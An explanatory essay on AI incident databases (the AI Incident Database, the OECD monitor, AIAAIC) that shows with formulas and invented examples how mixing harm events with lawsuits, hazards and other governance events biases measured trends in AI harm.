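# Mixing harm events with governance events in AI risk trend data

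## What AI incident databases record and what a harm trend should measure

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an AI system harmed someone, nearly did, or seemed likely to. Most records are based on news articles. A typical record includes a title, a date, a short description, the names of the companies and people involved, and links to the coverage.

Researchers draw mainly on three of these collections. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, takes submissions from the public, which human editors review. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automatically selects events from world news. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also covers algorithms and automation. In the first half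 of 2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", or potential dangers, in the OECD monitor (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026).

The word "incident" is broad on purpose. In the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), who directs the nonprofit behind the AI Incident Database, reviewed the alternatives. "Accidents" and "failures" excluded intentional harm, "hazards" did not describe events, and "recalls" and "crashes" were too specific. "Incidents" covered nearly everything, which makes the term more suitable for an archive than for a statistic.

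### The headline numbers and who uses them

People who want to know whether AI is doing more damage usually start with the number of records per year. The most widely circulated figures come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of that report, put the AI Incident Database's total for 2024 at 233, the highest yet and 56.4% above 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) put the 2025 total at 362, a further rise of 55%. Until 2022, the annual total had stayed under 100.

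The OECD monitor produces higher counts because it gathers news automatically and in many languages. Its monthly total peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month moving average was 326. Stanford HAI took these figures with the monitor's filter set to incidents, so they exclude hazards. It wrote that the two databases "both show a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents".

Both editions of the AI Index report 233 incidents for 2024, although past years' totals keep changing, according to a footnote in the later edition. If Stanford HAI reused the old number, the 55% figure compares counts taken soon after each year ended. That would be fairer than comparing a new count with one that contributors have had longer to add to.

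The word "reported" in Stanford HAI's sentence is an important qualifier, but it tends to get less attention when others cite the numbers. In TIME magazine, Booth (2026) wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, then cited the AI Incident Database's growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, opens in a similar way, stating that AI systems are "increasingly implicated in harmful events" and that the database has gained 279 incidents since the beginning of 2025. It first describes the database as tracking "realized harm" and in the next sentence as a collection of "incidents of harm or near misses", although a near miss is not a realized harm.

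Users of AI incident data want a trend in harm, but the available figure is a count of records. In February 2026, Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked the public to predict the OECD's combined count of AI incidents and hazards in healthcare from February to May, a question posed by the drug company Roche. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident information. When Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, 42 said they would use trend results on a dashboard if they could trust them.

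### Four kinds of record

A record, meaning one entry in a database, can describe four quite different things.

A *harm event* is one in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI incidents with the risks companies disclose to investors, includes a case in which a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital.

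A *near miss* is an occurrence that would have led to harm if something outside the AI system had not prevented it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes a bank employee who intervenes when the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money, and a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not qualify, because its safeguard worked as designed.

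A *hazard* is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so, such as a chatbot flaw that testers find before it harms anyone. The OECD's main distinction in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) is between actual harms, which it calls "AI incidents", and potential dangers, which it calls "AI hazards".

A *governance event* is an action by a litigant, court, regulator, legislature or company to address AI harm or risk: a lawsuit, a fine, a recall, a new law. In February 2026 the OECD monitor carried an entry headed "Meta Sues Over Deepfake-Driven Health Fraud in Brazil". Somebody committed the fraud, so there is harm in the story, but the news that produced the entry was a company going to court. A governance event that responds to a particular earlier harm event is a *follow-up event*. Such events reach the press easily. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, *When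 AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026)

According to a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents, legal action, regulatory orders and financial settlements are more often public, and more likely to attract reporting, than other responses.

Records do not come with these labels. For one set of 100 incidents, the AI Incident Database publishes a field that separates harm from near misses: 41 incidents caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear or unknown. A *mixed count* is a total that includes records of different kinds. The healthcare question on Good Judgment Open explicitly asks for a mixed count. The total of 362 incidents for 2025 is also a mixed count, though less obviously, because the AI Incident Database accepts near misses as well as harm.

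### One case, one record or five

The number of records in an incident database depends heavily on its rule for opening a new one. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he can safely double the dose of his heart medicine. He does so and spends two weeks in hospital, and the consequences continue for two years.

| Date | What happens | Kind of event | Records, at one per harm | Records, at one per news event |
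|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The man falls ill; a local paper prints a short item | Harm event | 1 | 1 |
| June 2024 | A national newspaper publishes a long investigation | More coverage of the same harm event | 0 | 1 |
| January 2025 | The family sues the chatbot's developer | Governance event (follow-up) | 0 | 1 |
| September 2025 | A regulator opens an investigation | Governance event (follow-up) | 0 | 1 |
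| April 2026 | A legislature passes a law on medical advice from chatbots | Governance event | 0 | 1 |

Counting one record per harm gives yearly totals of one, zero and zero. Counting one per news event gives two, two and one, which makes 2025 look as bad as 2024 although the chatbot hurt nobody in 2025. The law is hard to classify even with full information, because it is a follow-up event if its sponsors had this man in mind, but belongs to no single harm if they had in mind a dozen cases or cases still to come.

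Small changes to the story would also change how the event is classified. It would have been a near miss if a pharmacist had noticed the dose and refused to fill the prescription, and a hazard if a researcher had drawn the same advice out of the chatbot during a test.

AI incident databases differ in how they separate harm events from governance events. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a later lawsuit or regulator's response does not by itself create a new incident. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so coverage of the same story months later can create a new entry.

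Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many of the entries covered lawsuits or were general articles about how chatbots respond to people in distress. After the researchers removed the general articles and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These counts are too small to establish a trend, but they show that most of the nearly tenfold rise in entries did not come from new cases.

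### Three quantities a reader may want

Suppose that somebody had sorted every record and merged every duplicate. "Is harm from AI rising?" would still have three possible meanings.

A harm trend may measure the number of harm events in each period, counted by the date they occurred, or *event date*. This is the natural count for anyone asking how many people or organizations AI is hurting. The event date often differs from the *record date*, which the database assigns to the record. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the record date, the record date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of them it was at least 485 days later. Counting by record date therefore places some of one year's harm in the next.

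A harm trend may instead measure the number of harm events per unit of *exposure*, the amount of AI use in which harm could occur, such as conversations or miles driven. An engineer who wants to know whether a system is getting safer needs this rate, as does an insurer setting a price per vehicle. Aviation safety relies on the same kind of measure. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths since 1970, adjusted for passenger miles. McGregor gives the example of driverless cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies deploy them more widely, so total crashes can still rise.

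A harm trend may also measure total severity, the sum of the damage across all harm events. A count of events gives a warehouse accident that put 24 people in hospital the same weight as a single fraudulent payment. A government planning compensation or medical care needs to know how badly people are hurt as well as how often.

A little notation makes the relations between these quantities plain. Let H be the number of harm events in a period, E the exposure and s the average severity of an event. The rate is H / E and total severity is H × s. A database sees only part of H. If d is its *detection rate*, the share of harm events that ever reach it, then

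recorded harm events = d × E × (H / E).

Mengesha and colleagues also point out that raw counts conflate how likely people are to report incidents, how much AI is used, and how often harm occurs per use. A mixed count adds near misses, hazards, governance events and duplicates.

The number of records rose 55%, from 233 to 362, but this increase alone doesn't show whether harm per unit of AI use rose or fell. Even if every record was a separate harm event and the detection rate did not change, harm per unit would have fallen by 22% if relevant AI use doubled over the year, but risen by 29% if use grew by only 20%.

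Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in an estimated 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of such conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7, while their share of the total fell from roughly 60% to 33%. It could therefore be correct to report both that the problem grew and that chatbots became safer.

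These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot and count bad responses rather than injuries. Mengesha and colleagues gave a probability of only 58.6% that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling. Still, a count of database entries could not have separated a change in use from a change in harm per conversation.

Trends in severity can differ just as sharply from trends in the number of incidents. In the AI Incident Database, the same researchers found two matching incidents for 2024, with one harm each, and 12 for 2025, to which their software assigned between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total. Two broad entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The OECD monitor also has broad entries. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake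 AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is a single entry for a year of fraud, harassment and misinformation. It is clearly wrong to count such an entry as one harm, and also to let one rough estimate outweigh everything else in the database.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, points to dependency and subtle persuasion, harms that build up slowly and rarely produce a discrete event for a journalist to report. A total built from incidents will miss much of this harm, no matter how carefully the recorded incidents are weighted.

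Of the three quantities, the first to estimate is the number of harm events by date of occurrence. It is the numerator of the rate, and calculating total severity requires the same list of distinct events, with a weight for each.

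## How mixing event types changes the measured trend

In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed a single total of about 19,565 "incidents & hazards". Of its 20 newest records, six describe harm that had already happened, such as a breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organizations. Ten describe near misses or hazards, including a Swiss regulator's warning about AI-driven cyberattacks and Elon Musk's remarks on human extinction. The other four are governance events: three lawsuits and a copyright settlement.

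This news shows how varied the events in a total can be, although two days are not a representative sample. The monitor classed all four governance events as incidents, so a reader who filtered out the hazards would still have ten records, only six of which are harm events.

Treating growth in a combined count of harm and governance events as growth in harm creates an error that can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The examples below use invented numbers to make the error easy to see.

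### The total as a weighted average

With H still the number of harm events in a period, let M be the number of near misses and hazards together, and G the number of governance events. The mixed count is

N = H + M + G.

Assume for now that every record is in the right class and that no duplicates remain. Write g for a growth rate from one period to the next, and s, with a subscript, for a class's share of the first period's total. Harm events then add g_H × H records, near misses and hazards add g_M × M, and governance events add g_G × G. Dividing the sum by N gives

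g_N = s_H g_H + s_M g_M + s_G g_G.

The total's growth rate is an average of the three classes' growth rates, weighted by their shares at the start. Statistical offices break down GDP growth the same way. *Contribution to GDP growth (national accounts)*, from the French national statistics office INSEE, defines a component's contribution as its growth multiplied by its weight in the previous period. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Contributions to growth* (2021) calls the calculation straightforward for additive data. Counts of records are additive as long as each record belongs to only one class.

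Since the three shares sum to one, s_H equals 1 − s_M − s_G. Substituting this and subtracting g_H from both sides leaves the bias, the gap between the growth of the total and the growth of harm:

g_N − g_H = s_M (g_M − g_H) + s_G (g_G − g_H).

Each term is a share multiplied by a difference in growth. A large class does no damage if it grows at the same pace as harm, while a small class can do a great deal if it grows much faster. Here is an invented database over two years:

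| Kind of record | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth | Contribution to total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm events | 70 | 77 | 10% | 7 points |
| Near misses and hazards | 10 | 15 | 50% | 5 points |
| Governance events | 20 | 50 | 150% | 30 points |
| All records | 100 | 142 | 42% | 42 points |

Harm events grew by 10% and the total by 42%, a bias of 32 percentage points. Each other class contributes its first-year share of the records multiplied by the difference between its growth rate and that of harm events. Near misses and hazards contribute 0.1 × 40 = 4 points, and governance events contribute 0.2 × 140 = 28 points, or seven-eighths of the bias.

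The bias in the trend disappears if all three kinds of record grow at the same rate. Suppose the 70, 10 and 20 records became 140, 20 and 40. The total and the number of harm events would both have doubled, so the trend would be right, even though the total would exceed the number of harm events by 43% in both years.

The two terms can also cancel. If harm events went from 70 to 77, near misses and hazards from 10 to 5, and governance events from 20 to 28, the total would grow by 10%, the same as harm events. The match would be a coincidence and might not hold the following year.

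An equivalent formula needs less information. Let h₁ and h₂ be the shares of harm events among all records in the first and second period. Then

1 + g_H = (1 + g_N) × h₂ / h₁.

In the invented database, total records grew by a factor of 1.42, while the harm share fell from 70% to 54.2%. Multiplying total growth by the ratio of the new harm share to the old one (1.42 × 0.542 / 0.70) gives 1.10, the correct growth factor for harm. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the remaining records divide between hazards and lawsuits.

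The formula can also be used to test a published trend. The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose from 233 to 362. If harm events had stayed flat, their share of the total would have fallen by 36%, for example from 70% to 45%. Such a fall seems unlikely in a single year, since the database's editors do not open a new incident merely because someone sues. Mixing event types probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though it could explain part of it.

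The trend in incidents is much less certain in the OECD monitor's data. Earlier in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues took counts from the monitor that totaled 14,530 records, 37% of them hazards. By December the total was about 5,000 higher. Based on the total alone, the number of incidents could have grown by anywhere from 0%, if every added record was a hazard, to 55%, if none was. This range assumes that the monitor did not remove or reclassify older entries.

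### The direction of the bias

Mixing can hide growth in harm as well as exaggerate it. In another invented database, harm events rise from 100 to 130 while governance events fall from 50 to 20, so the total is 150 in both years. Governance events start as a third of the records, and their growth rate is 90 percentage points below that of harm events, so the bias is −30 points, which cancels the 30% growth in harm.

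This could happen for ordinary reasons. A large settlement might resolve most of the pending claims, a court might combine hundreds of suits into one case, or a legislature might restrict the right to sue. Readers who already suspect that incident totals are inflated may be slow to notice an error in this direction, because a flat line doesn't look inflated.

Mixing the two kinds of event has more likely biased the trend upward in recent years, at least for generative AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tracked both kinds in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents. From 2023 to 2025, incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled, while lawsuits over such systems roughly tripled. If lawsuits had made up a hypothetical 20% of the combined records in 2023, the combined total would have grown by about 120%, compared with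 about 100% for incidents alone.

The comparison is loose because the lawsuits come from a database that concentrates on the United States, many of them are about copyright, and the incidents include near misses. Still, governance events grew faster than incidents in this comparison, and when that happens a mixed count overstates the growth of harm.

Trout and colleagues also built a mixed index. They scaled each of four series to equal 1 in 2023 and averaged them: the AI Incident Database's incidents, the lawsuits, and two series of disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which include banned accounts and content reported to a child protection center. The average weights each series equally, however many events it contains, so the result depends heavily on which series are included. The index was 3.77 in 2025. Without the OpenAI series it would have been 2.54, and without the AI Incident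 Database 5.94. Leaving out both the database and the lawsuits raised it to 145.8, an artifact of missing company data for 2023.

The report describes the index as a mixture of harms, thwarted misuse and legal allegations that doesn't separate near misses from actual harms. This mixture matters little for the report's own question, whether incidents were growing more slowly than AI use, because the usage index rose about 19-fold, far more than the incident index did whichever one of its series is left out. But a range of 2.5-fold to sixfold would be a weak answer to the question of how much harm grew, and even that range would assume that the index measures harm.

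### Acceleration without accelerating harm

Counting both event types together can also change the shape of a trend. For example, a database might start with 90 harm events, growing at a constant 10% a year, and 10 governance events, growing at a constant 60% a year.

| Year (invented data) | Harm events | Governance events | All records | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | – |
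| 1 | 99.0 | 16.0 | 115.0 | 15% |
| 2 | 108.9 | 25.6 | 134.5 | 17% |
| 3 | 119.8 | 41.0 | 160.8 | 20% |
| 4 | 131.8 | 65.5 | 197.3 | 23% |
| 5 | 144.9 | 104.9 | 249.8 | 27% |

The total's annual growth rate rises from 15% to 27%, so a chart of the total would look like a problem getting out of control. The rate rises because governance events, which grow 60% a year, increase from 10% of the records at the start to a third by year 4. If this continued, the total's growth rate would approach 60% while harm events kept growing at 10%.

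Demographers know this effect well. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002) showed in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* that the change in a population's growth rate equals the average change in the growth rates of its parts plus the variance of those rates. Because a variance is never negative, the growth rate of the world's population would keep rising if every country's population grew at its own constant rate, unless all the rates were equal.

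In the invented database, the variance at the start is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0225. The theorem applies to continuous time, so for yearly steps we divide the variance by one plus the total's growth rate. That gives 0.0225 / 1.15, or 2.0 percentage points, which matches the rise from 15% to 17% in the table.

The variance in growth rates can even outweigh a slowdown in the rates themselves. Vaupel and Canudas Romo found that this happened with world population in the late 1970s. The average change in countries' growth rates was −0.459 per 10,000 a year, but the variance added 0.787, so the world's growth rate still rose by 0.328. The same could happen with AI records. If growth in the invented database slipped from 10% to 9% for harm events in year 2, and from 60% to 58% for governance events, total growth would still rise from 15.0% to 15.8%.

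Claims about acceleration need more care than claims about growth, because if several kinds of record each grow at a constant but different rate, the growth rate of their total rises. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier AI, presents the AI Incident Database's yearly totals of 149, 233 and 362 under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". The yearly increase rose from 84 records to 129, but the growth rate was 56% and then 55%, which is steady exponential growth. If these figures are accurate, either the different kinds of record grew at about the same rate or the growth rate of at least one fell, but three yearly totals aren't enough to tell which.

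### Governance events as delayed products of harm

So far the growth of governance events has been a number from nowhere. In reality many of them are follow-up events, so their number depends on how much harm came before. A simple model for these is

G_t = Σ λ(k,t) · H(t−k),

where the sum runs over all delays k. H(t−k) is the number of harm events k years before year t, and λ(k,t) is the average number of governance events that each of them produces in year t. If λ(1,t) is 0.05, then every 100 harm events of the previous year lead to five governance events this year. Added up over all delays, λ can exceed one, since a single injury may lead to a lawsuit, an investigation and a fine. New laws that respond to no particular harm event need a separate term.

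If 100 harm events occur every year but a growing share of the victims sue a year later, the count of harm events stays flat while the count that includes lawsuits rises.

| Year (invented data) | Harm events | Share of last year's harms that lead to a suit | Governance events | All records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 5 | 105 |
| 2 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 110 |
| 3 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 120 |
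| 4 | 100 | 40% | 40 | 140 |

The total rises by a third in three years, and faster each year, although harm has not changed. The last column would look the same if there were no lawsuits and harm events had risen from 105 to 140.

The share of victims who sue depends not only on how badly they are hurt but also on the law and on whether others have won in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. According to the AI Incident Database, plaintiffs in roughly two thousand other pending lawsuits had been waiting for that verdict as a precedent. A verdict like this could prompt many new lawsuits over older injuries, even if no new injuries occurred.

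*Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) estimates that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States through 2002. Claims surged through the 1990s, mainly because of people with noncancerous injuries. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that these cases made up 90% of new claims by then, and that a growing share of claims came from industries such as textiles and paper, where workers did not routinely handle asbestos. Claims for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, doubled from 1994 to 2002 but remained a small proportion of the total.

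Asbestos can cause real harm without causing cancer, for example by impairing the lungs. But the total number of claims could not show whether more people were falling ill or more of those with milder injuries were suing. It also could not show how the number of cases of the deadliest disease was changing.

The delay distorts the measured trend even if λ never changes. Suppose half of all harm events lead to a governance event exactly two years later, and no harm events occurred before year 1.

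| Year (invented data) | Harm events | Governance events | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 3 | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 130 |

Harm peaks in year 2, but the total number of records peaks in year 3, when harm falls by 25% and the total rises by 17%. A government that had just introduced an effective safety rule might therefore conclude that the rule had failed. Even if harm stopped altogether after year 4, the database would still gain 45 records in year 5 and 35 in year 6.

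If harm grows at a constant rate and λ stays the same, governance events soon grow at that rate too, and the delay does not distort the growth of the total. The total becomes misleading when the trend in harm changes. For a while it grows faster than harm after a slowdown, as in the table, and more slowly than harm after a sudden jump. Suppose harm events have been growing 10% a year, with half of them again leading to a governance event two years later, and then jump by 50% in a single year. The total rises by only 38%, because that year's governance events follow from harm events that happened before the jump. A mixed count is therefore least reliable around turning points, when people most want to consult it.

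Allmendinger and colleagues avoid the problem by treating later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident, which sets λ to zero in the model. Some delay can still remain, because a harm event may be recorded after it happens.

### Running the model backwards

Epidemiologists have used the same kind of equation for decades to estimate HIV infections. People infected with HIV typically fall ill years later, so if epidemiologists know how long the illness takes to develop, they can work back from later cases to earlier infections. The review *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* traces this method, called back-calculation, to Brookmeyer and colleagues, who started from AIDS diagnoses.

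In *When Did HIV Incidence Peak in Harare, Zimbabwe?*, Lopman and Gregson (2008) estimated how many of the city's registered deaths were due to AIDS and combined this with studies of how long people survive after infection (a median of 11.3 years in their middle scenario). They found that new infections most likely peaked between 1988 and 1990. The city's recorded death rate was lowest in 1988, at 2.6 per 1,000 people, so anyone relying on deaths would have seen the epidemic begin just as new infections were at or near their highest.

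The Harare study suggests several difficulties with using lawsuits and fines to estimate harm from AI in the same way. When Lopman and Gregson let the number of infections vary freely from period to period, the estimates jumped up and down and sometimes went below zero. They had to assume that infections followed a smooth curve, and the estimated peak depended partly on the curve they chose.

The infection estimates also depended on how completely deaths were registered. If a constant share of deaths had gone unregistered, the estimated level of infection would have been too low, but the year of the peak would have been right. A share that changed over time would have biased both the level and the year. The share of AI harms that lead to lawsuits seems likely to change in this way, because the law is moving quickly. AI lawsuits also have no equivalent of the survival studies, which independently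 measured the delay between infection and death. Even if the delay between an AI harm and a lawsuit were measured in one period, it may not hold in the next if a verdict or a new statute changes people's reasons to sue.

The last few years would be the hardest to estimate, because this year's lawsuits contain little information about this year's harm. Estimates of HIV infections in Harare based on deaths had the same problem, since few of the people who had recently caught HIV had died by the time the data ended.

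## What the main databases count

How much a mixed count misleads depends on which kinds of event it includes. The AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC all collect "incidents", but their rules differ on near misses, lawsuits and how large a part AI must play in the harm.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database records sources and events separately. A *report* is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An *incident* is the editors' short account of one event, to which they can attach any number of reports. The yearly totals are counts of incidents.

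Atherton and McGregor released Version 2 of the database's editorial guide in October 2026. It defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. "Near harm" is the guide's term for a near miss, so the incident total includes near misses. The total can also include unproven allegations, because the editors do not rule on whether every claim is true.

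The guide has three other terms that affect the count:

- An *issue* is an alleged harm or near harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". This corresponds to a hazard.
- A *variant* is a separate event that repeats a known incident, with the same AI system, much the same causes and much the same harm.
- A *response* is a concrete action that somebody takes because of an incident, such as a recall, an investigation, a fine, a lawsuit or a refund.

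Editors decide whether a source describes an incident by asking five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? A general risk or trend is not enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may remain unknown.
3. Did the AI help to cause the harm? Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
4. Did anyone suffer harm, or come credibly close to it? Thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage do not qualify unless the outage had serious consequences.
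5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

These questions exclude forecasts, benchmark failures and demonstrations of attacks that nobody has carried out. They also separate similar cases. Filing a legal brief with citations that a chatbot invented is an incident, but it normally isn't one if the lawyer catches the citations in a private draft.

A lawsuit, recall, sanction or apology does not create a new incident when it is a later stage of the same event. In the guide's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice is added to the existing incident. In the invented case of the man who doubled his heart medicine, the national newspaper's investigation would be a second report, and the lawsuit and the regulator's inquiry would be responses. The new law would count as a response only if legislators tied it to his case or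 to a clearly defined group of cases.

A lawsuit can still lead to a new incident record if it reveals an unrecorded harm. Atherton and McGregor rank court filings and recall reports among the best sources for starting a record, and note that a recall notice may establish incidents that nobody had documented. Such a record belongs with the harm events because the lawsuit or recall has raised the detection rate rather than added a governance event. More litigation can therefore raise even a well-kept incident count, but only by the number of harms it uncovers.

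Older records may not follow these rules. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "a growing rule set", and Version 2 applies by default to new records and to those that editors are actively revising. In a copy of the database, the title of Incident 995 begins "The New York Times Sues OpenAI and Microsoft", and its date is December 27, 2023, the day the newspaper sued. The record looks like a governance event, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because the alleged harm is the earlier copying of articles to train AI models.

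### Where the line between incidents and issues came from

The database began in 2020 with incidents only. After two years it had more than 300 incidents and a backlog of reports that described a danger but did not meet its criteria for an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed the second category because of this backlog.

One example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The editors had at least nine reports about Palestinians passing through these systems, but were waiting for a known case of misidentification before opening an incident. Treating the reports as issues let the editors keep them in the database without deciding whether the surveillance was itself a harm.

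McGregor and colleagues drew on two older models, from computer security and aviation. Computer security separates known vulnerabilities from events in which data leaks. Aviation databases separate "accidents", which involve injury, death or sufficient damage, from less serious "incidents". The AI Incident Database follows computer security in separating events from risks. Because it groups near misses with harm, its users can't count serious harm the way an aviation analyst can by counting accidents.

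Issues are easy to leave out of a count because the AI Incident Database made them available as a separate, growing list. Users can also search incidents and issues together, but a count based on that search would include hazards.

Variants create a bias in the opposite direction. McGregor and colleagues introduced them because a single system may fail in the same way thousands of times, and editors cannot write up every case. They proposed numbering each variant after the original incident, so the third variant of incident 120 would be 120.3. If editors file repeated harms this way, the incident total does not rise. The total is then closer to a count of distinct failures than a count of harm events, and it will miss growth that comes from a widely used system failing in the same way again.

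How often this happens depends on the editors. Under version 2, they may open a new incident instead of a variant if merging the events would hide distinct actors, locations or institutional responses. They may also keep one record for a whole campaign, such as an influence operation, and another for a single event within it, so the same harm can count twice.

### The OECD monitor

The monitor's definitions come from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), which aimed for clarity "without being overly prescriptive". An incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm may be:

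- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these. Neither definition addresses near misses. If a bank employee stops a voice-cloning scam just before the victim sends the money, the case is most naturally read as a hazard, because the loss was possible but did not happen. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also reads the OECD's definition of an incident as excluding near misses. The AI Incident Database would count the same event as an incident.

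Lawsuits appear among the monitor's incidents partly because the definition counts a breach of intellectual property law as a harm, and a copyright suit alleges such a breach. A classifier that treats the allegation as fact will label the harm as having already occurred.

Software applies the definitions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

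1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an event. The monitor retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, checks the rest and labels them as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
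3. The same two models classify each article in the event from its text. The event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. A further model, o3-mini, writes a title, summary and tags from three of the articles. It also compares the event with the ten most similar records and decides whether to group them.

The majority of an event's articles determines its label, so an event that the software first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles read as hazards. The label therefore depends partly on what journalists chose to emphasize. After a real injury, articles about whether such products are safe could outnumber those describing what happened.

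The models reject nearly everything they process, so a small change in how strictly they filter can have a large effect on the count. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 and an average of 30. Its list had about 18,579 records in late October 2026 and about 990 more in early December, an increase of a little over 20 a day. If the models wrongly accepted one in every hundred events they now reject, they would add about ten records a day, raising the daily number by nearly half.

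This sensitivity makes the OECD's November 2024 change of method important for reading trends. Before then, the monitor selected events with what the OECD calls "traditional machine learning techniques". The OECD is now relabeling the older records with the new method, which should remove some that do not belong. But its description refers to incidents and hazards that the monitor had already collected. If the relabeling covers only those, it would lower the earlier counts without adding the events that the old method missed, and growth since 2024 would look steeper than it was.

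The method seems to have changed again since the OECD wrote that description. Each record includes a generated explanation of its label, and by October 2026 these explanations referred to two classes that are not in the methodology. "Complementary Information" covers articles about "societal or governance responses or updates". "Beneficial Use" seems to cover AI used only to counter some outside harm, without causing new harm. The OECD list gives a total only for incidents and hazards, so the software presumably leaves out articles in the new classes.

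By definition, most governance events belong in Complementary Information, but the monitor does not always put them there. In October 2026, it listed an Australian class action against Meta as an incident because the plaintiffs alleged harm to children. The new class could also distort the trend even when it is applied correctly. If it removes lawsuits only from the date it was introduced, incidents will appear to fall, or to grow more slowly, without any change in harm. The methodology does not give that date.

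The OECD also plans to supplement news reports with court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which may raise the total. If it attaches them to existing records, researchers will be able to follow a harm through the courts. If it adds them as separate records, the mixed count will include more governance events.

### AIAAIC

AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. AIAAIC says its repository contains "incidents and controversies driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation". This scope still fits the original purpose, since an accusation can damage a company's reputation as much as an injury can.

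Its definition of an incident has at least two published versions. The 2025 version, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers sudden events that become public as a disruption or crisis and that cause or could cause harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a version without the clause about harm. Under either version, near misses can qualify as incidents, as can hazards that become public through a sudden event.

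*Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of the harms of speech generators, reported that AIAAIC sorted its entries into four classes: system, incident, issue and data. Only the incidents were harms or hazards, so a count of all entries would include some that describe a system or a dataset rather than an event.

AIAAIC has no class called "controversy", although the word is in its name. The closest of its four classes is probably "issue", and descriptions of the repository use the two words almost interchangeably. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) wrote of more than 1,500 "incidents and issues" based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, legal and other reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which introduces a database of failures by AI agents, describes AIAAIC's basic unit as an "incident or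 controversy".

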